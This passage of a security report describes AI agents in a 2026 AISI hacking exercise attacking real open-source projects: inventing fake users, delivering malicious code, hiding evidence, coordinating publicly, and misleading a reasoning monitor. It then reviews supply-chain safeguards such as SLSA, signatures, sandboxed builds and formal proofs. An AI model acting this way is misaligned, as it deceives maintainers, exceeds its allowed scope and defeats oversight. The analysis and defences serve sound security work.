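AISI later searched all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine runs were of Mythos 5, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
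| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of runs | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

If the runs had been independent and the conditions equal, a gap as large as the one between 9 of 43 and 1 of 35 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but either assumption could be wrong.

The runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed these messages. A single agent's decision could therefore lead to unsanctioned actions in several runs. The actions were also concentrated in a few chains of behaviour. KC, a reader who summarised the technical report in a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, counted seven such actions in the most serious run.

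The conditions may not have been equal either. In some runs, AISI accidentally gave agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one, so the task appeared unsolvable within its stated limits. If one model received more of these faulty prompts than another, it had more reason to look for a solution outside those limits. The Hacker News points out that AISI never presented the split as a comparison and that the technical report does not establish that the conditions matched.

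Even a perfectly matched comparison would give a rate only for this exercise, in which all the agents had their filters off and were trying to break into a network. A developer asking for a bug fix is a very different situation.

### AISI's explanation and its critics

AISI believes the agent was trying to complete its task and kept trying other approaches when the obvious ones failed. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, but the prompt did encourage persistence with the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The faulty instructions made a hard task harder, but they can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because some agents with the correct instructions also took unsanctioned actions.

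The agent was still trying to find the flag, as AISI had told it to, and had no hidden goal, but it chose the wrong means.

Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. The criticism is fair, and AISI accepts part of it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. But the set-up explains only how the agent could reach a real project, not why it invented a reviewer once it got there.

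In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier compares the models to a genie that grants a wish too literally. After reading the prompt, he concludes that they found loopholes in the rules but didn't break any. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. GitHub confirmed to AISI that the agents had broken its terms of service, but the exercise's rules did not mention those terms.

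Out-Law adds that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. But the incident embarrassed AISI, which disclosed it, and Demir and the maintainer had dealt with the pull request in public before AISI's report appeared. Another reader of Schneier's blog asked what gives such organisations the right to attack outsiders. The Minnesota researchers had faced a similar objection, but unlike AISI, they had meant to deceive maintainers. AISI told the affected people afterwards and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

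### Did the agent recognise that its target was real?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent's reasoning contained evidence for both beliefs. AISI returned to the question in the autumn by rerunning the decisive moment in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

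An agent on a long task periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. In the original run, Mythos 5 called the real developers "personas" in its summary, so its later steps relied on its own false description. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and corrected wording like this. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and let the model continue from there.

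Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared for one in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope.

A stronger correction had more effect. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples. This partly supports Schneier, because the explicit rule stopped most of the attacks. But Mythos 5 had no loophole to exploit in the three samples where it continued.

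The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a settings file for Claude in the repository, although many human developers have one. In 17% it made the circular argument that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that would let the agent continue. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that help finish a task. They had no access to the training process, so this remains a hypothesis.

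Motivated reasoning could also weaken monitoring. In September, Anthropic found that a monitor that reads its models' reasoning would have missed a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The monitor relied on the model's claims that everything was simulated and concluded that no real harm was occurring. A reviewer who relies on a false change description makes a similar mistake.

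Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation of that incident, which had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. In the four incidents Anthropic examined, its models did not try to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. In AISI's exercise, the agent behind the pull request did try to conceal evidence, and one agent publicly offered to cooperate with others.

### Other models in the same position

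Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Unlike the original exercise, the test gave every model the same scenarios.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
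|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

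Compared with the original counts, these figures are much better evidence that Mythos 5 is more inclined to do this than GPT-5.6 Sol. They also show that the behaviour is not confined to one model or company. The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but this was mostly because it saw practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might go further.

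Some rates are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its rate could be too low.

Anthropic thinks the apparent improvement in its newer models comes from training changes that reduced biased reasoning. Another possible explanation, from AISI, is that the newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as their main disagreement.

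Results also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic built its own simulation of the incident with the uploaded package, using a task that could be solved only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of those runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in at most 1% of runs.

### What has happened since

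In its October assessment, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The company had already accepted that failures in both security controls and model behaviour contributed to the incident, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, and had paused some of its external cyber evaluations.

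In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests at the time, which may or may not be connected. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation before its release. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

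AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

METR is due to review the incident independently, and Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts with it. As of early December, METR had apparently not published its findings. The investigation METR (2026) released in August covered a different case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. So far, the detailed public analysis comes from the institute that ran the exercise and the company that built the model.

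## Checks that do not rely on the author's account

Sinan Can Demir's test of the malicious code in July did not depend on anything the agent wrote. Other safeguards don't depend on the author's account either, but each covers only one step between the edit and the release, so an attacker can pass several of them and still deliver a backdoor. The xz-utils packages had valid signatures, and an ordinary reproducible build would not have detected the backdoor. Comparing the packages with the public repository would have revealed the altered script.

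### A second person with a verified identity

The most detailed public rules on approval come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The highest of the four levels in SLSA's Source track requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the one used for releases. The author can be one of the two. If the author edits the change during review, the reviewers must approve the new version.

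SLSA defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the project, so an agent can't be one. If a developer asks an agent for the leap-year fix and then approves it, only one trusted person has agreed, and the change still needs approval from a second. Under this rule, the endorsement from an invented user in July 2026 would not have counted as an approval, although it could still have influenced the people whose approval did count.

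The rule guarantees that a second person agreed to the change, but that person may still have missed a problem. In one experiment, 21% of human reviewers who were not prompted to think about security noticed a missing check on negative numbers. If two such reviewers worked separately and their misses were unrelated, at least one would notice it 38% of the time (1 − 0.79²). When the author is one of the two trusted people, only one person reviews the code without having written it, so the figure stays at 21%. SLSA also recommends that reviews cover security, which probably matters more than the number of reviewers, given how much a short security instruction helped reviewers in another experiment.

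In the xz-utils case, the two trusted people would have been Jia Tan and Lasse Collin. Collin might have questioned the new test files, but he couldn't have read their contents in a diff. Przymus and Durieux point out that Jia Tan had also created the project's GitHub organisation and repository, and therefore owned both. An owner can usually switch off an approval rule.

Checking who a contributor is would make fake identities harder to use. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) review possible defences against the xz attack in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, an analysis they call preliminary and partly speculative. They cite Debian, whose package maintainers meet in person and check identity documents before vouching for a newcomer's cryptographic key. Projects could also ask for a digital identity like those EU countries issue, at least before promoting a contributor to maintainer.

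An identity check connects an account to a person others can hold responsible. But attackers can steal an identity, or bribe or blackmail its owner. Some honest developers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as writing privacy software that their government dislikes.

Even correctly verifying who requested a change can lead people to trust a harmful one. In 2023 Jia Tan asked Google's automated bug-finding service, OSS-Fuzz, to stop testing xz with a feature that the backdoor later needed. The stated reason, that the feature didn't work with the service, was true. A bot correctly confirmed that Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz with a history of contributions, and labelled the request "ready to merge". Google's staff quickly approved it.

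The main drawback of requiring a second approval is that it takes a second person's time, which many small projects can't supply. Lins and colleagues suggest that companies that profit from open-source software should pay for it or lend developers. xz now has a second maintainer, a long-term contributor who took on the role after the attack.

### Owners for build scripts and limits for agents

A second approval is more useful if it comes from someone who knows the file. Code-hosting sites let a project assign owners to files or folders and block changes to them until an owner approves. The rule depends only on which files changed, so a commit titled "Fix typo" still needs the build owner's approval if it touches a build script. This is a small burden in a project with several experts, but it causes delays when the only owner is away.

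Build scripts should have designated owners because they can alter a program without any visible change to its source code. Automated workflows should have them too, as should binary test files, which were used to hide the xz-utils backdoor. Ownership would have helped little against Jia Tan, who had taken over much of the work on the build system by 2023 and would probably have been its owner. The script that activated the backdoor was never in the repository, so no rule about repository files would have applied to it.

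The stray character that disabled the Landlock safety feature was in the repository, and another owner might have noticed it. The build process tried to compile a short piece of code and treated any failure as a sign that Landlock was unavailable, so a typing error disabled the feature just as an old operating system would have. Changing the tool may be more reliable than asking people to look harder. Przymus and Durieux report that the developers of the build tool CMake considered hardening this kind of check, and that the developers of Autoconf, a similar tool, have been adding syntax checks.

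Permissions limit the damage an agent can do even if every reviewer believes its description. An agent that fixes date calculations needs to edit source and test files and propose a change, but it doesn't need to approve that change, edit the release workflow or hold the password for publishing a package. After an attack on the release process of the coding agent Cline, *Clinejection Incident Analysis and Release-Pipeline Hardening for WordPress/Drupal Agent Teams* (victorstack-ai, 2026) advised projects to run AI jobs that read outsiders' text separately from release jobs. It also advised giving automated jobs read-only access by default and allowing only the job that makes a release to write.

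This is one developer's advice rather than a test result, but the attempted attack on Datadog supports the general idea, since permissions and branch rules limited the damage.

Limits of this kind reduce the speed that makes agents attractive, since a person has to take over at certain points. They also don't guarantee that code inside the permitted area is safe. In the leap-year example, the line that switches off a check on incoming data could be in the file that the agent was supposed to edit.

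### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The author keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. If someone has changed even one character of the file, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact file. It is good protection against an outsider who swaps the file on a download site, but the check passes whether the signed file contains a bug fix or a backdoor. Jia Tan uploaded four release archives for xz 5.6.0, each with a signature file. A user who verified them would have correctly concluded that they came from an authorised maintainer.

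Signatures would have been more useful against the PHP attacker, who logged in to the server with passwords and used other people's names. If the server had required a signature on every commit, a stolen password alone wouldn't have been enough. The rule has to be enforced, because most people ignore a label that says a commit is unverified. GitHub put that label on the tj-actions commit, but it didn't stop the attack.

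Transparency logs are public records of everything that someone has signed and published, so the owner of a stolen key can notice a release that they didn't make. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes collections of vetted software components that would combine such logs with review by several parties, and argues that this would have made the xz backdoor much harder to activate. The logs probably wouldn't have helped, because Jia Tan signed the releases openly and a log would have shown a maintainer publishing new versions as usual. Other parts of the proposal, such as testing components in isolation, are more relevant to xz.

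### Provenance and the SLSA source levels

Provenance extends the idea of a signature from a file to its history. The code-hosting platform, not the author, records who made a change, when, and which rules applied. SLSA's first full version covered only how software is built, but a release candidate of version 1.2, published for comment in November 2025, adds requirements for source code (SLSA, 2025).

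| Source level | What the project must do | What a user of the software learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Exactly which version they have |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record how each version came about | Who changed what and when |
| 3 | Have the platform enforce the project's own technical rules | That those rules applied to this version |
| 4 | Have two trusted people review every change to protected branches | That no single person could change the code alone |

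(The format in which a platform reports these levels to users lists only levels 0 to 3, presumably an oversight.)

Some of the less prominent requirements address methods used in past attacks. Projects must prevent anyone from moving or deleting version labels, which would have blocked the main step of the tj-actions attack. Platforms must also prevent anyone from rewriting the history of a protected branch. The agent in the July incident rewrote the history of its own branch to remove evidence, but this rule wouldn't have applied because branches for unfinished proposals normally aren't protected.

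SLSA lets a project permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as the update bot Dependabot, from review, which saves a lot of tedious work. The condition is that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A simple bot that copies version numbers may meet this condition, but a coding agent probably could not, because a stranger may be able to steer it by leaving instructions in a bug report.

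Provenance can't show that a change is harmless, or even that the reviewers understood it. SLSA requires platforms to display changes to text files in readable form but only recommends this for other files, which is where the xz backdoor was hidden. The levels also don't cover code from before a project adopted them, so a project could reach level 4 with an old backdoor still in place.

SLSA's separate requirements for builds are meant to assure users that nobody has tampered with the software and that they can trace it to its source. If Linux distributions had accepted only packages that an independent build service made from the repository, they would have rejected Jia Tan's hand-made packages. Jia Tan would then have had to put the script in the repository, where anyone could read it.

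### Comparing a release with its source

Developers write software in a repository, a maintainer makes a release package from it, and a distribution compiles that package into the program that people run. One check compares the repository with the package, and another compares the package with the compiled program. Whether reproducible builds would have exposed the xz backdoor depends on which comparison is made.

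The first comparison was possible on the day of the release. GitHub automatically generates archives from the repository, and Lins and colleagues note that the release page for xz 5.6.0 offered these beside the four that Jia Tan had uploaded. Only the uploaded archives contained the altered script.

The comparison would also have turned up innocent differences, which Przymus and Durieux call normal. These differences help explain why people rarely made the comparison. To tell an altered script from a standard one, a reviewer has to run the same versions of the tools and compare the results. Collin did something like this by hand for version 5.4.5. Since the attack, developers have written tools to help distributions check packages, but projects can make checking much easier by not adding generated files.

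Reproducible builds address the later step. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes how an independent monitor could use them to watch a software archive:

1. It finds every source package that has changed since the last release.
2. It compiles each of these packages again.
3. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each result and compares it with the one the archive has published.
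4. It raises an alarm if any of them differ.

If the two builds match, this shows that the program came from the source package that the monitor used. The comparison would catch a backdoor added during compilation by the archive or by someone who had broken into it. To make the comparison possible, developers have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, and someone has to run the second build.

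The monitor would have missed the xz backdoor. According to Lins and colleagues, distributions built from Jia Tan's package, so the altered script ran as part of the build. A monitor that started from the same package would have run the same script, produced the same backdoored library and reported a match. Reproducible builds could have exposed the attack only if they had started from the repository, which did not contain the altered script. The library would then have been clean and the hashes would have differed.

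Neither comparison helps when the repository contains the malicious code and everything downstream matches it, but comparing a new version with an older one can still show what has changed. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tried this on the compiled xz library, comparing version 5.4.7 with the compromised 5.6.0. One model summarised the differences, and another judged from the summaries whether the update was malicious. Neither had the changelog, so the developers' account could not skew the result.

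GPT-5 gave the right answer whether it used its own summaries or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini was right when it used GPT-5's summaries, but judged the update harmless when it used its own. Three right answers out of four is encouraging, but all four concern the same famous attack, which may be in the models' training data. A maintainer would also want to know how often the models flag an honest release as malicious.

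### Running the code in isolation

Isolation can protect the build itself. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) starts from developers' expectation that compilation reads source code and produces a program, while testing reads test files and produces a report. The xz script broke this pattern by extracting code from test files during compilation. In a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what a process can access, each phase has only the files it needs. The script would have had no test files to extract code from, and the library would have been built without the backdoor.

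This check doesn't require anyone to recognise the hidden code or doubt the commit message. However, the project has to define what each build phase may read, and real builds are often untidy enough to make this laborious. The check also doesn't protect against harmful code in ordinary source files, which compilation is supposed to read.

A reviewer can also run the finished software in isolation and observe what it does, as Demir did. Observation can help outside a sandbox too, as it did in the tj-actions case and when Andres Freund noticed slow logins.

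A clean test run proves much less than a suspicious one, because it shows only what the code did under the conditions tested. The xz backdoor ran commands only for someone with a particular private key, so a tester without the key could have tried thousands of logins without seeing an unauthorised command. The only sign would have been slower logins, and the tester would have needed a record of earlier login times to notice them.

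Running hostile code is also risky, as Demir's test showed. A project that does this regularly needs disposable machines with no passwords on them and someone with time to investigate odd results.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A formal proof can cover every possible input within stated limits, not just those a tester tries. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof must then show, step by step, that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

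Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. For the same reason, a maintainer doesn't need to trust the agent that wrote the proof, so proof checking is the most complete alternative to believing the agent's description of the change.

The largest public demonstration came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. The project also found bugs that nobody had noticed for years.

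The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to find crashes. The researchers turned what these tests check into a formal property, and Claude wrote proofs that a checker called Rocq verified. The proofs cover 239 entry points, where fuzz tests pass data to a library, and show that for any input under 64 MB the program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

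The proofs are far stronger evidence than passing the tests, and because they concern the compiled program, they would also cover errors introduced during compilation. They assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Claude also had to patch some of the libraries first. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with some other material, and has invited others to check the work.

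A proof that a program never crashes does not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't have to cause a crash. For example, a program can accept a negative number that it should reject and still keep running.

A proof of this kind would have missed the xz backdoor. According to Przymus and Durieux, the attack appears to have targeted a different type of processor and particular Linux distributions, so a RISC-V program built from the repository wouldn't have contained the backdoor. The proof's entry points also come from fuzz tests, and a project's maintainers decide what those tests cover. Jia Tan had already used that power to remove one feature from testing.

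A different specification could have ruled out the backdoor, for example by stating that a compression library never alters the functions of the program that loads it. Nobody had a reason to write that down before March 2024. Specifications are most useful against dangers someone has already imagined, while a person reading code can sometimes notice problems they hadn't thought to look for.

### When the specification is empty

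If the agent writes both the specification and the code, the maintainer is again relying on the author's account. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how little a successful verification can mean. They reproduced an earlier research system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming problems, ten times each.

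The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those included no formal guarantee about their results, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Another 3.4% had a guarantee that didn't refer to anything defined in the specification. Only 1.9% had one that did, and that share stayed below 3% on two harder sets of problems.

The contrast is a little unfair to the programs, because a promise can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, and the original system hadn't been instructed to use one. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this and blame the practice of reporting a single success rate. A maintainer who saw only "99% verified" would still badly misunderstand what the verifier had checked.

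Even a promise that refers to the specification may be too weak. Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass even though it is wrong. Vempaty and colleagues designed their system to require a link to the specification, but between 11% and 15% of the programs it verified failed hidden tests.

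*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a practical case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of Anthropic's software kits, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this a very good way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the model and specification behind it. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, though the experiments with Dafny support that claim.

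The effort has therefore shifted from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. For the leap-year fix, a person could write a short specification that defines the number of days between two dates. Stating everything that the rest of the program must never do would take longer.

### Plugin4Shell: a missing check

People extend coding agents with plugins from online marketplaces. To prevent a plugin's owner from swapping in malicious code later, a marketplace can "pin" the plugin to the exact version that someone reviewed. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four popular coding agents had been requesting the pinned version without confirming that they received it.

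Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all had a flaw that let whoever controlled a plugin's repository deliver different code from the version that had been approved. The agent would install that code without any action by the user and report that it had installed the approved version. The code then had the same access as the agent, often everything that the employee using the agent can reach.

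According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the repair is a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, but Microsoft had not. Google did not plan to release one because it was retiring Gemini CLI. AIR sells protection for agent plugins and says its own customers were safe, so its more dramatic descriptions call for some caution, but two vendors took the flaw seriously enough to fix it.

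The organisations most let down had reviewed the code and pinned the version, as they should have. They had no sign that the last step was missing, because a check that never runs looks the same from outside as one that always passes. A team can tell the two apart by giving the check something it should reject. For example, it can offer its installer a plugin that doesn't match the pin, or submit a harmless unapproved change to see whether the platform blocks it.

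### Rules for contributions from agents

Open-source projects have also begun to set rules for code that AI tools write, and most of these rules concern who is responsible for the code. Under the Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants, an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A person has to review everything the tool wrote, take responsibility for it and add the line. Under the same guidance, contributors should also name the tool.

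Fedora's council approved a policy in October 2025 that likewise holds the human contributor accountable. Reviewers may use AI tools but may not let them make the final decision on a contribution. Since April 2024, Gentoo, another Linux distribution, has banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks of AI agents in December 2025. One is that people trust an agent's explanations too readily. OWASP also recommends giving agents no more autonomy than a task requires. OpenSSF's 2025 guide to instructions for AI code assistants suggests security instructions for developers to put in the assistant's prompt and reminds them that they remain responsible for the result.

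Disclosure rules depend on the author's honesty, so they are of limited use against deliberate deception. An agent that invents a satisfied user, as the one in July did, is unlikely to label its pull request as AI-written. Gentoo's ban also depends on honesty, because reviewers cannot reliably recognise AI-written code. But the rules give maintainers a simple reason to reject a contribution that nobody will take responsibility for, without having to prove that anything is wrong with it.

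Przymus and Durieux propose crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who ran it. If the tool got the credit for work like Jia Tan's translations, a long list of small fixes would be weaker evidence about the person who submitted them. This also works only if the platform can identify which changes a tool made.

### The safeguards against five known attacks

The table shows whether each safeguard would have worked against the four earlier attacks and the July 2026 attempt. "Would have" means the safeguard would have exposed or blocked the attack if the project had enforced it. "Might have" means the outcome would have depended on details, such as how carefully a reviewer read the change. These are judgements based on the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the attacks with each safeguard in place.

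Some checks show what really happened, such as the comparison in the Linux case and the observed runs in the tj-actions and July cases. Reproducible builds guard against tampering during compilation, and no-crash proofs guard against accidental memory errors. Both do badly here because none of these five attackers relied on either danger.

| Safeguard | xz-utils, 2024 | Linux, 2003 | PHP, 2021 | tj-actions, 2025 | AI agent, July 2026 |
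|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an independent second person | Might have | Might have | Would have | Might have | Might have |
| Owners for sensitive files | Would not | Might have | Might have | Would not | Might have |
| Limits on what an account or agent may do | Might have | Might have | Might have | Might have | Would have |
| Source provenance and protected version labels | Would not | Would have | Might have | Would have | Would not |
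| Comparison of the release or copy with the main source | Would have | Would have | Would not | Might have | Would not |
| Reproducible build from the release package | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not |
| Build with its phases kept apart | Would have | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not |
| Isolated run under observation | Might have | Might have | Might have | Would have | Would have |
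| Proof that the program cannot crash | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not | Would not |
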